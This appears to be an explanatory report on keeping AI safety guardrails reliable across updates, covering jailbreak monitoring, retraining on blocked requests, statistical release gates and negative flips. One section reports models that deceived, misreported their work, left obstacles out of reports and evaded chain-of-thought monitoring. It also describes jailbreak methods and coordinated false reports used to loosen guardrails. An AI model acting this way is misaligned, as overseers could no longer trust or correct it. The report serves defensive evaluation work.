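The system counts kinds of harm because a long prompt written for one purpose can make the model ignore the new question and answer the original one. Ten such answers would all be harmful in the same way, so they would count only once.

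At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks, but it caught 79% of successful GCG attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks, several times as many as the detector did. It missed others mainly because the language model in the second step could not reliably separate nonsensical text from the question.

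The two systems also make different mistakes. Of the jailbreaks that the self-labelling detector missed, 57% drew a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. The team doubts that active monitoring's labels are accurate enough for automatic retraining. It suggests that analysts review what active monitoring flags and add confirmed attacks to the training data, which would give the self-labelling detector some examples of attacks it can't yet recognise.

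### What happens to blocked requests

Active monitoring requires an answer from the main model. If the guardrail blocks a request before it reaches that model, there is no answer, so nothing in live traffic shows whether the block was right. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a university that learns the grades only of students it admits.

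A developer has two easy ways to handle blocked requests when retraining a guardrail, and both cause problems. The first is to keep the guardrail's own label. If it blocked a nurse's question about a lethal dose, that question goes into the training data as harmful, and the next version becomes more confident in blocking similar questions. The second is to leave blocked requests out. In a talk summary published by PyData, a speaker from the payments company Stripe warns that a fraud detector trained only on payments that went through would see too little fraud and "forget" how to detect it. A guardrail trained only on the traffic it let through could likewise become worse at detecting old attacks.

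De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels. A common adjustment gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the missing ones, but if the guardrail blocks every question about lethal doses, there are no labelled cases of that kind to weight.

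The developer therefore has to obtain some of the missing labels. Stripe can't observe the outcome of a payment it blocks, so Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, recommends randomly letting through some payments that the company would otherwise block. A guardrail developer can usually label blocked requests without the risk of letting them through, because a reviewer can still read their text. If the right verdict depends on the answer, the developer can run the request through the main model and judge the answer without sending it to the user.

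The choice of which blocks to review affects which mistakes reviewers find. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) examines a model that selects which actions another system carries out, and so also selects its own training data. It proposes reviewing rejected cases at a known rate that doesn't depend on the model's scores. For a guardrail, this means a blocked request scoring 0.99 has the same chance of review as one scoring 0.51. If reviewers looked only at blocks near the threshold, they would never find the requests that the guardrail wrongly blocked with high scores.

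In the earlier example, the guardrail blocks about 11,000 requests a day. Reviewing a random 2% means reading about 220, of which about 200 would be harmless. Each reviewed request represents 50 blocked ones, so the developer can estimate that the guardrail wrongly blocks about 10,000 requests a day. The developer can then retrain on the reviewed requests with their corrected labels, leaving out the blocks that nobody reviewed. Giving each reviewed request 50 times the normal weight makes harmless questions count in proportion to how often the guardrail blocks them.

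Random review is much less useful for finding missed attacks. With only 20 attacks among the nearly 10 million requests let through, a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. To find them, the developer needs a targeted search, such as active monitoring, and reports from users and red teams.

### Adapting without retraining

Some failures can be fixed without retraining the guardrail. A guardrail may interpret a request correctly but lack information about a particular company's rules, such as whether staff may share a client's details with a colleague. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn such rules from reported mistakes without changing the guardrail's weights.

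At the end of each day, a stronger language model reads the reported mistakes and writes up to three general policies, such as one allowing staff to share public information. The system also looks for groups of similar cases whose correct verdicts differ and writes narrower rules for them. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the most relevant policies and rules and adds them to the guardrail's prompt.

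A policy based on one mistaken report could cause many wrong verdicts. LiSA therefore counts the cases that support each general policy (*s*) and those that contradict it (*c*), and computes a cautious estimate of how often the policy will be right:

confidence = the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution

The Beta distribution describes which accuracy rates are plausible given the counts of supporting and contradicting cases. The system uses a policy only if its confidence is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the confidence after *s* supporting cases is 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)). This is 0.22 after one case, just under 0.55 after four and 0.61 after five. A policy with one contradiction needs about seven supporting cases to reach the threshold.

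Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two privacy benchmarks and a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, in simulations of five or ten days with 50 or 60 requests a day. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail, the score on separate test cases rose from 81.8 to 96.2. A simpler method that writes general policies without the narrow rules or the confidence check reached 93.6.

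The confidence check helped when the team reversed a random 20% of the reported labels. LiSA still scored 91.7 with the check but fell to 85.4 without it. The simpler method fell to 85.7. The score also depended on the quality of the model that writes the policies. With correct labels, using Flash-Lite for this job as well cut the score from 96.2 to 91.5.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. In the simulation, LiSA receives a report of every mistake. Real users complain when a guardrail blocks them, but an attacker who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it. Live reports would therefore make the guardrail more permissive. Attackers could also coordinate false reports, which are harder to resist than random errors. Five consistent reports could be enough to activate a policy.

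The support counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because when LiSA writes a policy, it counts every report from that day with the same correct verdict as support, even if the report concerned something else. Six unrelated complaints about wrong blocks could give a new permissive policy enough support on its first day.

Uber can also adapt its guardrail without retraining, by editing the written lists of what each agent may do. Pal and colleagues tested two rounds of edits by dividing their benchmark into three parts and scoring each version on a part not used to write it. The miss rate was 11.5% for the original lists, 5.1% after one round and 2.7% after two. The false-block rate fell from 4.8% to 2.7%, then rose to 3.9%, a difference of only about four messages. Because each version was tested on different examples, some of the improvement may come from easier test cases.

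Neither study compared its method with regular retraining, so any comparison rests on how the methods work. Editing such a list should work better than retraining when a company changes an agent's purpose, because the new rule takes effect without a new training set and a reviewer can see exactly what changed. Pal and colleagues also tried a fine-tuned classifier and found that it got worse when the policy changed or when they used it for an agent outside its training data. LiSA is a better fit when a customer has a handful of reports about an unwritten local rule, because that is too few for retraining and one customer's rule shouldn't change the guardrail for everyone else.

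Both methods depend on a model that can follow written policies. Uber's has 30 billion parameters and let through at least 99% of harmless requests in the team's model comparison. A 3-billion-parameter model given the same task let through only 49% to 67%. Developers of small classifiers will therefore often have to retrain. Longer policies also take longer to process. Uber limits the processing time by reusing most of the computation, since about 93% of the text its guardrail processes is the same for every request.

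Retraining is also the better choice when the guardrail doesn't recognise an attack. A policy that forbids help with poisons is no use if the model can't detect that a coded message is about poison.

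## Release gates: when a new version is blocked

A measurement is a release gate if its result can stop developers from releasing a new version, and a tracked metric if they only record and discuss the result. The same measurement can serve as either. Zheng and colleagues used the science test on which Ministral lost five points only as a tracked metric.

A release gate needs rules that the developer sets before seeing the test results. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends writing down which results block a release, which lead to further review and which start an incident response. Zhou warns that without such rules, even well-designed tests may not affect what a company does. Zhou also recommends a frozen regression suite, a compact set of tests that covers the system's main uses and the failures seen so far. Developers run it after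 every change to the model, prompt or reference documents and compare the results with earlier ones. For a guardrail, the suite would include attacks that once got past the guardrail and harmless requests that the guardrail once blocked.

### Three rules for passing

The simplest rule is an absolute bar, such as allowing the new version to miss at most 5% of the harmful test prompts. The developer can base the bar on how serious the harm is and doesn't need to run the old version. But a good guardrail can get much worse and still clear the bar. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) required a marketing assistant to complete at least 80% of its test tasks, although it usually completed about 92% to 95%. A new version could fail two and a half to four times as many tasks as usual and still pass.

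Even a gate that allows no misses can pass a guardrail with a high miss rate if the test is small. If a guardrail catches all *n* harmful prompts in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper 95% limit). A perfect score on 30 prompts is compatible with a miss rate of 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts without a miss.

Alternatively, the developer can require the new version to be no worse than the previous one. This would block a version whose miss rate rose from 2% to 4%, which a fixed limit of 5% would allow. However, the standard changes with every release, so if each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the losses can add up.

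Comparing every candidate with the same fixed reference version prevents this. The reference has to run on the current test set, because its old scores came from different and often easier prompts. It also becomes less useful with age, since a new guardrail can easily beat a two-year-old reference and still be worse than the version it would replace. Developers can use both comparisons, as Zheng and colleagues did when they compared a candidate's safety with that of the current version and its usefulness with that of the original.

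### How much proof to require

A rule that the new version must be "no worse" is incomplete until the developer decides how to treat chance. Suppose the old version of a guardrail misses 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts, or 2%, and the new version misses 30, or 3%. If each version had its own random sample of *n* = 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ would be

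standard error = √( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *n* )

The standard error of the difference is 0.70 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference is 1 ± 1.96 × 0.70, or about −0.4 to 2.4 points. The new version could be slightly better than the old one, or it could miss more than twice as many attacks.

Some gates block a release only on proven harm, which means that the whole interval must lie above zero. Here it doesn't, so the new version goes out. Other gates require proof of non-inferiority. The developer chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the gate will accept, and the new version passes only if the data rule out a larger loss. Medical researchers use the same method to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment isn't much less effective than the standard one. Only the upper limit matters, so the test is usually one-sided, with 1.645 in place of 1.96:

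observed difference + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left side is 1 + 1.645 × 0.70, or about 2.1 points, which is above the 1-point margin, so this gate blocks the new version. The table shows whether each gate would block the new version for other results, if the old version misses 20 prompts.

| Misses by the new version, out of 1,000 | Gate that blocks only on proven harm | Gate that requires proof of non-inferiority within 1 point |
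|---|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | Release | Release |
| 20 to 34 | Release | Block |
| 35 or more | Block | Block |

With 1,000 prompts, both gates are often wrong. If the old version's true miss rate is 2% and the new version's is 3%, the proven-harm gate will release the new version about 70% of the time. If both have a true miss rate of 2%, the non-inferiority gate will block the new version about half the time. It even blocks a new version that misses exactly as many prompts as the old one, because 1,000 prompts are too few to rule out a one-point increase in the miss rate.

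The remedy is a larger test. The number of prompts needed for each version is

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ margin²

Here *z*α is 1.645, which limits the chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin to 5%. The other constant, *z*β, is 0.842, which gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing (80% power). If both true miss rates are 2% and the margin is 1 point, then

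*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.0392 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,400

A margin of half a percentage point would require four times as many prompts, about 9,700 per version. The smaller margin may be necessary for the worst harms, because going from 2% to 3% lets through 50% more attacks.

A guardrail that takes 100 milliseconds per prompt can process 2,400 prompts in four minutes. Collecting that many prompts is harder because someone has to label them correctly and keep them out of the training data. Generated variants are a poor substitute because a guardrail that misses one variant of an attack will probably miss others. For *n* prompts with *m* variants per attack and a correlation of *r* between the variants' results, the effective sample size is *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With 24 attacks, 100 variants of each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,400 prompts provide as much information as about 220 unrelated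 ones.

Harmless prompts are much easier to collect than harmful ones. For a guardrail with a false-block rate of 0.1%, ruling out a doubling of that rate takes about 12,000 harmless prompts per version. A service with 10 million requests a day receives that many requests in two minutes. A developer can therefore require proof that false blocks haven't risen much, but may have to accept weaker evidence about misses.

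These calculations treat the two sets of results as independent samples. In practice, developers run both versions on the same prompts. Comparing the results prompt by prompt can show whether the versions differ when the totals alone do not, as the next section explains.

### Testing each kind of harm separately

A guardrail can get much worse at something important even as its overall miss rate improves. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful prompts concern biological weapons. The old version misses 1 of these and 19 of the others, while the new version misses 10 of these and 8 of the others. Total misses fall from 20 to 18, but the miss rate for biological weapons rises from 2% to 20%.

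*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate gate for each category of risk. It is written for companies that build on a hosted model, which the provider may change without announcing a new version. A guardrail that runs on such a model can change in the same way. In the paper's example, a company that uses a model to write code adopts an update only if over 95% of the database code passes its tests, all structured output has the right format, and the security tests find no violations. If an update fails, the company reviews it and may adapt its prompts or switch to a fallback.

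The team tried the approach on seven of Anthropic's Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand through the web interface. Database and authentication code remained stable, but the output of tasks that required JSON, a structured text format, changed more between models. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in unrequested data. Such failures could break a company's software even when the model is better overall.

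However, the paper gives no pass rates, overall or by category, so it doesn't show that an overall score would have hidden these failures. Many of the comparisons are between larger and smaller models, not between successive versions of one model. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the provider had silently changed something, but they also found that identical prompts could pass on one run and fail on another. They chose their thresholds by intuition and leave open how to set them statistically.

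Testing more categories also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer divides a test into 40 slices, such as kinds of harm, languages and attack styles, and blocks a release if any slice shows a significant loss at the 5% level. If the slices are independent and the two versions are equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The gate would block 87% of versions that are just as good as their predecessors. Overlapping slices produce fewer separate alarms, but false blocks remain a problem.

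The usual corrections require stronger evidence from each slice:

- Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of slices, so that each slice must be significant at 0.125%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%.
- Holm's method ranks the slices from the strongest evidence of a loss to the weakest. It tests the strongest at 5% ÷ 40, the next at 5% ÷ 39 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't significant. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and can detect more losses when several slices have regressed.
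- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It compares the *k*th strongest result with *k* × 5% ÷ 40, which makes it more sensitive when many slices have regressed together.

All three methods make it harder to detect a loss in a single slice. Suppose each slice has 1,000 prompts per version and the miss rate in one of them doubles from 2% to 4%. An uncorrected one-sided test would detect this about 84% of the time, but with Bonferroni's correction it would do so only about 35% of the time. The other two methods do little better when only one slice has changed. To get back to 84%, the developer would need about 2,300 prompts in every slice.

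Retesting takes fewer resources. The developer tests every slice at the 5% level, repeats the test on fresh prompts for any slice that fails, and blocks the release only if a slice fails again. If the versions are equally good, about two of the 40 slices will need a second test, and the gate will wrongly block about 10% of releases. The gate will detect the doubled miss rate about 70% of the time. The developer needs a reserve of prompts that nobody has used for training or earlier decisions.

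Requiring proof of non-inferiority on every slice can block nearly every version that is as good as the old one. With 2,400 prompts per slice, an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing each slice, but its chance of passing all 40 is 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer would need about 6,900 prompts per slice, or 275,000 in total for each version. It is more practical to require proof of non-inferiority for overall misses and a few of the worst harms, and to check the remaining slices for proven losses.

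Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad version will pass. A version that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority gate. If a developer retrains and submits ten such versions, each tested on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The record of failed attempts is therefore part of the evidence about the version that passes.

### A gate in use over four weeks

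Maiorano followed one gate through 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases of a marketing assistant. The assistant hadn't yet launched to customers. Each run measured five things:

| Measure | Required to pass |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | at least 80% |
| Context kept across turns of a conversation | at least 90% |
| Response time for 95% of tests | under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
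| Answers that cite sources where needed | at least 80% |

A version passed if it met all five requirements. The gate rejected a version outright if a quality score fell below 70% of its target, and held it for engineers to examine if the shortfall was smaller. For safety, 70% of the target is 66.5%, so the gate rejected a version without human review only if it failed more than a third of its safety tests.

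The gate passed 36 of the 38 runs and rejected the first two, in which only half of the relevant answers cited a source. When Maiorano recalculated the decisions without the citation measure, both passed. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions, because the safety score never fell below 96%. The study therefore shows that the gate could catch a large and obvious citation failure, but it does not test whether the gate could catch a safety regression.

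Maiorano also reports that no version that passed the gate led to a rejection in later runs. This is weaker evidence than an absence of rollbacks in live use, because both results came from the same gate and there were no customers to find problems it missed. The study also had no comparison group of releases without the gate, so it can't show whether the gate improved the releases.

During the four weeks, the test grew from 59 questions to as many as 133, and the share of tasks completed tended to fall. Maiorano thinks the new questions were harder, which is plausible, but the assistant could also have become worse. Running one fixed reference version on every edition of the test would have distinguished the two explanations, since any drop in its score could only have come from the questions.

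People often disagreed with the gate about individual answers. Two evaluators judged 60 answers without knowing the gate's verdicts, and they agreed with it on 67% and 63% of them. Their Cohen's kappa scores were 0.17 and 0.00, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because 16 of the 20 answers that failed the gate were too slow, which an evaluator can't see in the text. But a separate check with a language model also rejected 9 of the 40 answers that had passed, for reasons unrelated to speed, such as invented product features.

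### One model held back, another released with known losses

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a main model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not meet OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning how well a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

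The public statements don't make clear which rule the model failed. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like an absolute standard. But The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports Jain as saying that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which sounds like a comparison. None of the reports gives the bar or the scores, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI set the rule before it saw the results.

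Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. A model that persists is more useful, but it may also be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. If OpenAI had averaged the two behaviours into one score, it could have missed the decline in safety.

In late October, OpenAI released a cheaper model from the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI says Terra is more likely than its own predecessor to stay within scope and be honest about obstacles, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for the cancelled model, followed nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

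OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though its tests had found some regressions. It disclosed them in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the report's summary, which covers Astra and a second model, Sol. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra release, to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI also found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, which resembles lowering a guardrail's threshold. The blogger thinks this change only partly solved the problem.

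OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported on its own work, then released GPT-6.2 Astra with a known loss in the same area. The loss may have been much smaller the second time, or OpenAI may have weighed it differently against the model's improvements elsewhere. Without the scores and the margin, outsiders can't tell why the two decisions differed.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Two releases in a row were therefore worse than their predecessors in this respect. Either OpenAI tracked this metric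 without making it a condition of release, or its gate allowed the losses.

### Whether people should be able to override a gate

One reason to allow overrides is that a gate can block a good version, for example because a test label is wrong or the policy has changed since someone wrote the test. Delay can also be dangerous. If attackers are using a jailbreak that the current guardrail misses, and the new version stops it but blocks slightly more harmless requests, keeping the old version may do more harm than releasing the new one. A rule against any increase in false blocks would have stopped Anthropic from releasing the classifier it trained after the report from Amazon's researchers.

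The people who can override a gate are often the people who want to release the new version. They see the results first and can nearly always find a reason why a particular failure doesn't count. Jain's remark that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off" is reasonable, but a company under commercial pressure could use it to justify almost any release. If staff override the gate whenever it blocks a release they want, it only tracks a metric and no longer prevents releases.

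How seriously staff should take a block depends on the gate's false-alarm rate. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate versions are truly worse than their predecessors. A gate that tests 40 slices without correcting for multiple comparisons would block nearly all of these 10, but also about 78 of the 90 good ones, so almost nine in ten blocks would be mistakes. Staff would soon learn to override it without looking. A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate that detects 80% of bad versions would block about eight bad versions and four or five good ones, so each block would deserve a proper investigation.

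A sensible compromise is to allow overrides but have someone other than the people who made the change decide on them. Zhou recommends separating developers from reviewers so that someone independent can challenge the safety case. Uber already requires a second person to approve each activation of its guardrail, and that person could also decide on overrides. The reviewer should record which test failed and why the release is still justified, and the failed cases should stay in the test for the next version. For the worst harms, a developer may prefer to allow no overrides and instead correct the test if it turns out to be wrong.

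There is much less reason to restrict overrides that block a release. A reviewer who distrusts a version should be able to stop it even if it has passed every test, because a mistaken delay usually does less harm than a bad release. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, discussed later, passed its tests, but OpenAI still had to withdraw it.

There is little evidence about how well people decide whether to release a version. Maiorano's gate could hold a borderline version for engineers to review and decide on, but none of the 38 runs produced one.

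## Comparing two versions case by case

A new version can pass a gate on its totals and still miss attacks that the old version caught. To find those attacks, developers make a diff, a record of what changed between two versions. A guardrail can have four kinds:

- An output diff lists the test items on which the two versions give different verdicts. It shows what the update did but not why.
- A data diff lists the training examples that the developer added, removed or relabelled. It can suggest a cause. If the new version blocks parents looking for lost phones, and the developer has just added 1,000 examples of people secretly tracking phones, the two are probably connected.
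- A settings diff compares the threshold, the prompt and the policy text. It is usually short enough to read in full, and when Uber edits the lists of what its agents may do, it covers the whole update.
- A weights diff compares the parameters or the internal activations. Retraining can change millions of parameters slightly, so a list of changed numbers means little to a reader. Activations can be more informative, but researchers need special methods to interpret them.

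For a release decision, the output diff matters most because it is the only one that records the guardrail's verdicts.

### Counting the cases that changed

In the earlier example, the old version missed 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the new version missed 30. Suppose the new version catches 5 of those 20 but misses 15 prompts that the old version caught.

| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
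|---|---|---|
| Old version caught it | 965 | 15 |
| Old version missed it | 5 | 15 |

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, and one that goes from wrong to right a positive flip. They measure regression by the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

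The negative flip rate here is 15 ÷ 1,000, or 1.5%, and the positive flip rate is 0.5%. The difference, one percentage point, is the rise in the miss rate. Because all these prompts are harmful, each negative flip is a new miss. A negative flip on a harmless prompt would be a new false block, so developers should count flips separately for the two kinds of prompt.

An exact McNemar test uses only the 20 cases that changed. If the two versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 is

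*p* = 2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] ÷ 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 cases from 20. The comparison of totals in the previous section found no significant difference between the same two versions. It allowed for the possibility that one version had received harder prompts, which can't happen when both run on the same ones.

The result depends on how many cases changed. All three rows below have 20 misses before the update and 30 after it.

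| Old misses fixed | New misses | Negative flip rate | McNemar *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 30 | 3.0% | 0.20 |

In the first row, every change was for the worse, which is hard to explain by chance. In the last row, the two versions share no misses, and a split of 30 to 20 could plausibly arise by chance.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts a non-inferiority gate needs. If two versions each miss 2% of prompts and disagree on 2%, the gate needs about 1,240 prompts for a one-point margin, compared with 2,400 for separate samples.

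The *p*-value of 0.04 exaggerates the evidence if many of the 15 new misses are variants of one attack.

The labels also have to match the current policy. When Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August, it wanted some verdicts to change. A comparison using the old labels would have counted every harmless question the classifier stopped blocking as a negative flip.

### When the totals are equal

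As in the earlier example of biological weapons, a total can hide a loss in one category. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts are in Polish and each version misses 20 prompts overall. The old version misses 1 Polish prompt and 19 others, while the new version misses 11 Polish prompts and 9 others. The new version has ten negative flips, all in Polish, and ten positive flips, all in other languages.

A McNemar test on all the prompts gives *p* = 1, but the miss rate in Polish has risen from 2% to 22%. A one-sided test on the Polish prompts alone gives *p* = 0.001, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 slices.

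A separate gate for Polish would have caught this regression, but only if someone had thought to create one. With a list of the cases whose results changed between versions, the developer can read the ten new misses and notice what they have in common. But almost any ten cases have something in common, so the developer should confirm the pattern on fresh Polish prompts before acting on it.

### Why a more accurate version can do harm

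*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies updates that disrupt what people have learned about a system. In its example, a doctor uses a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know this.

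The team tested the idea with a game in which paid players judged whether objects were defective. In each round, a player could accept an AI assistant's advice or do the work by hand, which was always correct but earned nothing. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16 cents. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. To make money, players had to learn which kinds of object it got wrong.

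After 75 of the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it introduced new kinds, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate assistant, because they had to relearn the assistant's weaknesses.

The parallel is imperfect because people who use a guardrail don't usually approve each verdict, but they build their own checks around what it catches. If a bank knows its guardrail blocks requests for help with gambling, its staff may stop looking for them in the chat logs. If an update then missed some of these requests, those misses would do more damage than the same number in a category that staff still check.

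Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the guardrail example, this is 965 ÷ 980, or 98.5%. It was only 40% when they retrained a simple model for predicting hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, even though overall performance improved.

### Flips from retraining alone

Some flips happen even when the developer hasn't changed the data or the design. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these disagreements were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no change in accuracy.

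Yan and colleagues found negative flips even when they started the new model from the old one's weights and continued training on new data, which is how many developers update a guardrail.

A developer can estimate how many flips come from retraining alone by retraining the old version on its old data with a different random start. If this produces 12 negative flips and the real update produces 15, the new data may have caused few of the 15. A gate that allowed no negative flips would block nearly every update, so it makes sense to reserve that rule for a short list of attacks that must never get through again.

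A guardrail that writes out its reasoning can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Running the old version twice on the same prompts shows how often this happens. Both versions also need to receive identical inputs. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) counts how often a guardrail changes its verdict on a query when retrieved documents are added around the query. If the old version received a request alone and the new one received it with documents, the documents could have caused the changed verdicts.

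Negative flip rates from different systems are hard to compare, because a model can't have more negative flips than errors. Yan and colleagues therefore divide by the rate they would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated:

relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate)

For the guardrail with 15 negative flips, this is 1.5% ÷ (98% × 3%), or 51%. It had about half as many negative flips as it would have if the two versions' errors were unrelated.

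### Training a new version to keep old successes

Developers can also reduce flips during training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors on examples that the old model had got right. They could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility reduced performance more.

Yan and colleagues tried much the same penalty on larger image classifiers, and it barely helped. When they trained the same design twice, the penalty reduced the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72%. Focal distillation, which trains the new model to produce scores close to the old model's, worked better. It gives training examples the old model got right six times the weight of those it got wrong. It reduced the negative flip rate to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

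The weighting must be chosen carefully. Copying the old model equally on all examples gave a rate of 3.90%, compared with 5.25% when copying it only where it was right, apparently because the new model can't learn the old one's behaviour from part of the data. Putting a very high weight on the correct examples raised both flips and errors above their original levels.

The best result came from ensembles, groups of models whose scores are averaged. Replacing one group of 16 models with another gave a negative flip rate of 1.70%, but a guardrail that must answer in under 100 milliseconds can rarely run 16 models.

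Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple adapted the idea to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). They studied what happens when a developer replaces one general model with another, such as Llama 1 with Llama 2, and retrains the adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits the model to one task. They then trained the new adapter further, moving its predictions towards the new model's where it predicted the next word of a training example correctly and towards the old model's where it did not.

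*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) deals with updates that add new classes to an image classifier. Its method gives the new classes a bonus during training and removes it when the model is in use. The model has to learn to recognise the old classes without the bonus, so its boundaries favour them. To limit the loss of accuracy on the new classes, it also learns from an ordinary model trained on all the classes.

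The table compares new models trained in the usual way with those trained to reduce flips.

| Study | Update | Negative flips (%) | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Same image model trained twice | 6.44 → 2.35 | 30.29 → 30.47 |
| Yan and colleagues | Larger image model | 4.89 → 2.92 | 25.85 → 26.53 |
| Ricci and colleagues | New image classes added | 9.15 → 6.09 | 32.88 → 32.76 |
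| Echterhoff and colleagues | Llama 1 to Llama 2, language understanding | 10.27 → 6.10 | 27.09 → 20.47 |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, language understanding | 3.09 → 3.33 | 21.98 → 22.14 |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, mathematics | 2.01 → 1.97 | 69.98 → 73.01 |

Apple's best result was with Llama, where negative flips fell by 40% and accuracy rose substantially. Much of the drop in flips comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. The relative rate fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. In Yan and colleagues' first experiment, it fell from 30% to 11%.

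The method did little for the two Phi updates in the table. On the mathematics test, the old model got only 3% of the answers right, so it had few correct answers to preserve, and making the new model more like it lowered accuracy by three points. Echterhoff and colleagues found that their method works best when the two versions are about equally accurate, as successive versions of a guardrail often are.

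Ricci and colleagues' method cut errors on the old classes by almost four points but left the overall error rate nearly unchanged, which implies that it did worse on the new classes. If a developer retrains a guardrail to recognise a new kind of attack, a method that protects old verdicts could make the guardrail worse at recognising that attack.

### The closest evidence from security

There seems to be no published study of negative flips between successive versions of a guardrail. The nearest work is *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025), which examines malware detectors updated in stages as new apps appeared. The study used three datasets, four detectors and five methods designed to stop a model from forgetting old data. In some cases, the updated detector missed 3% to 6% of the malicious apps that the previous version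 had detected.

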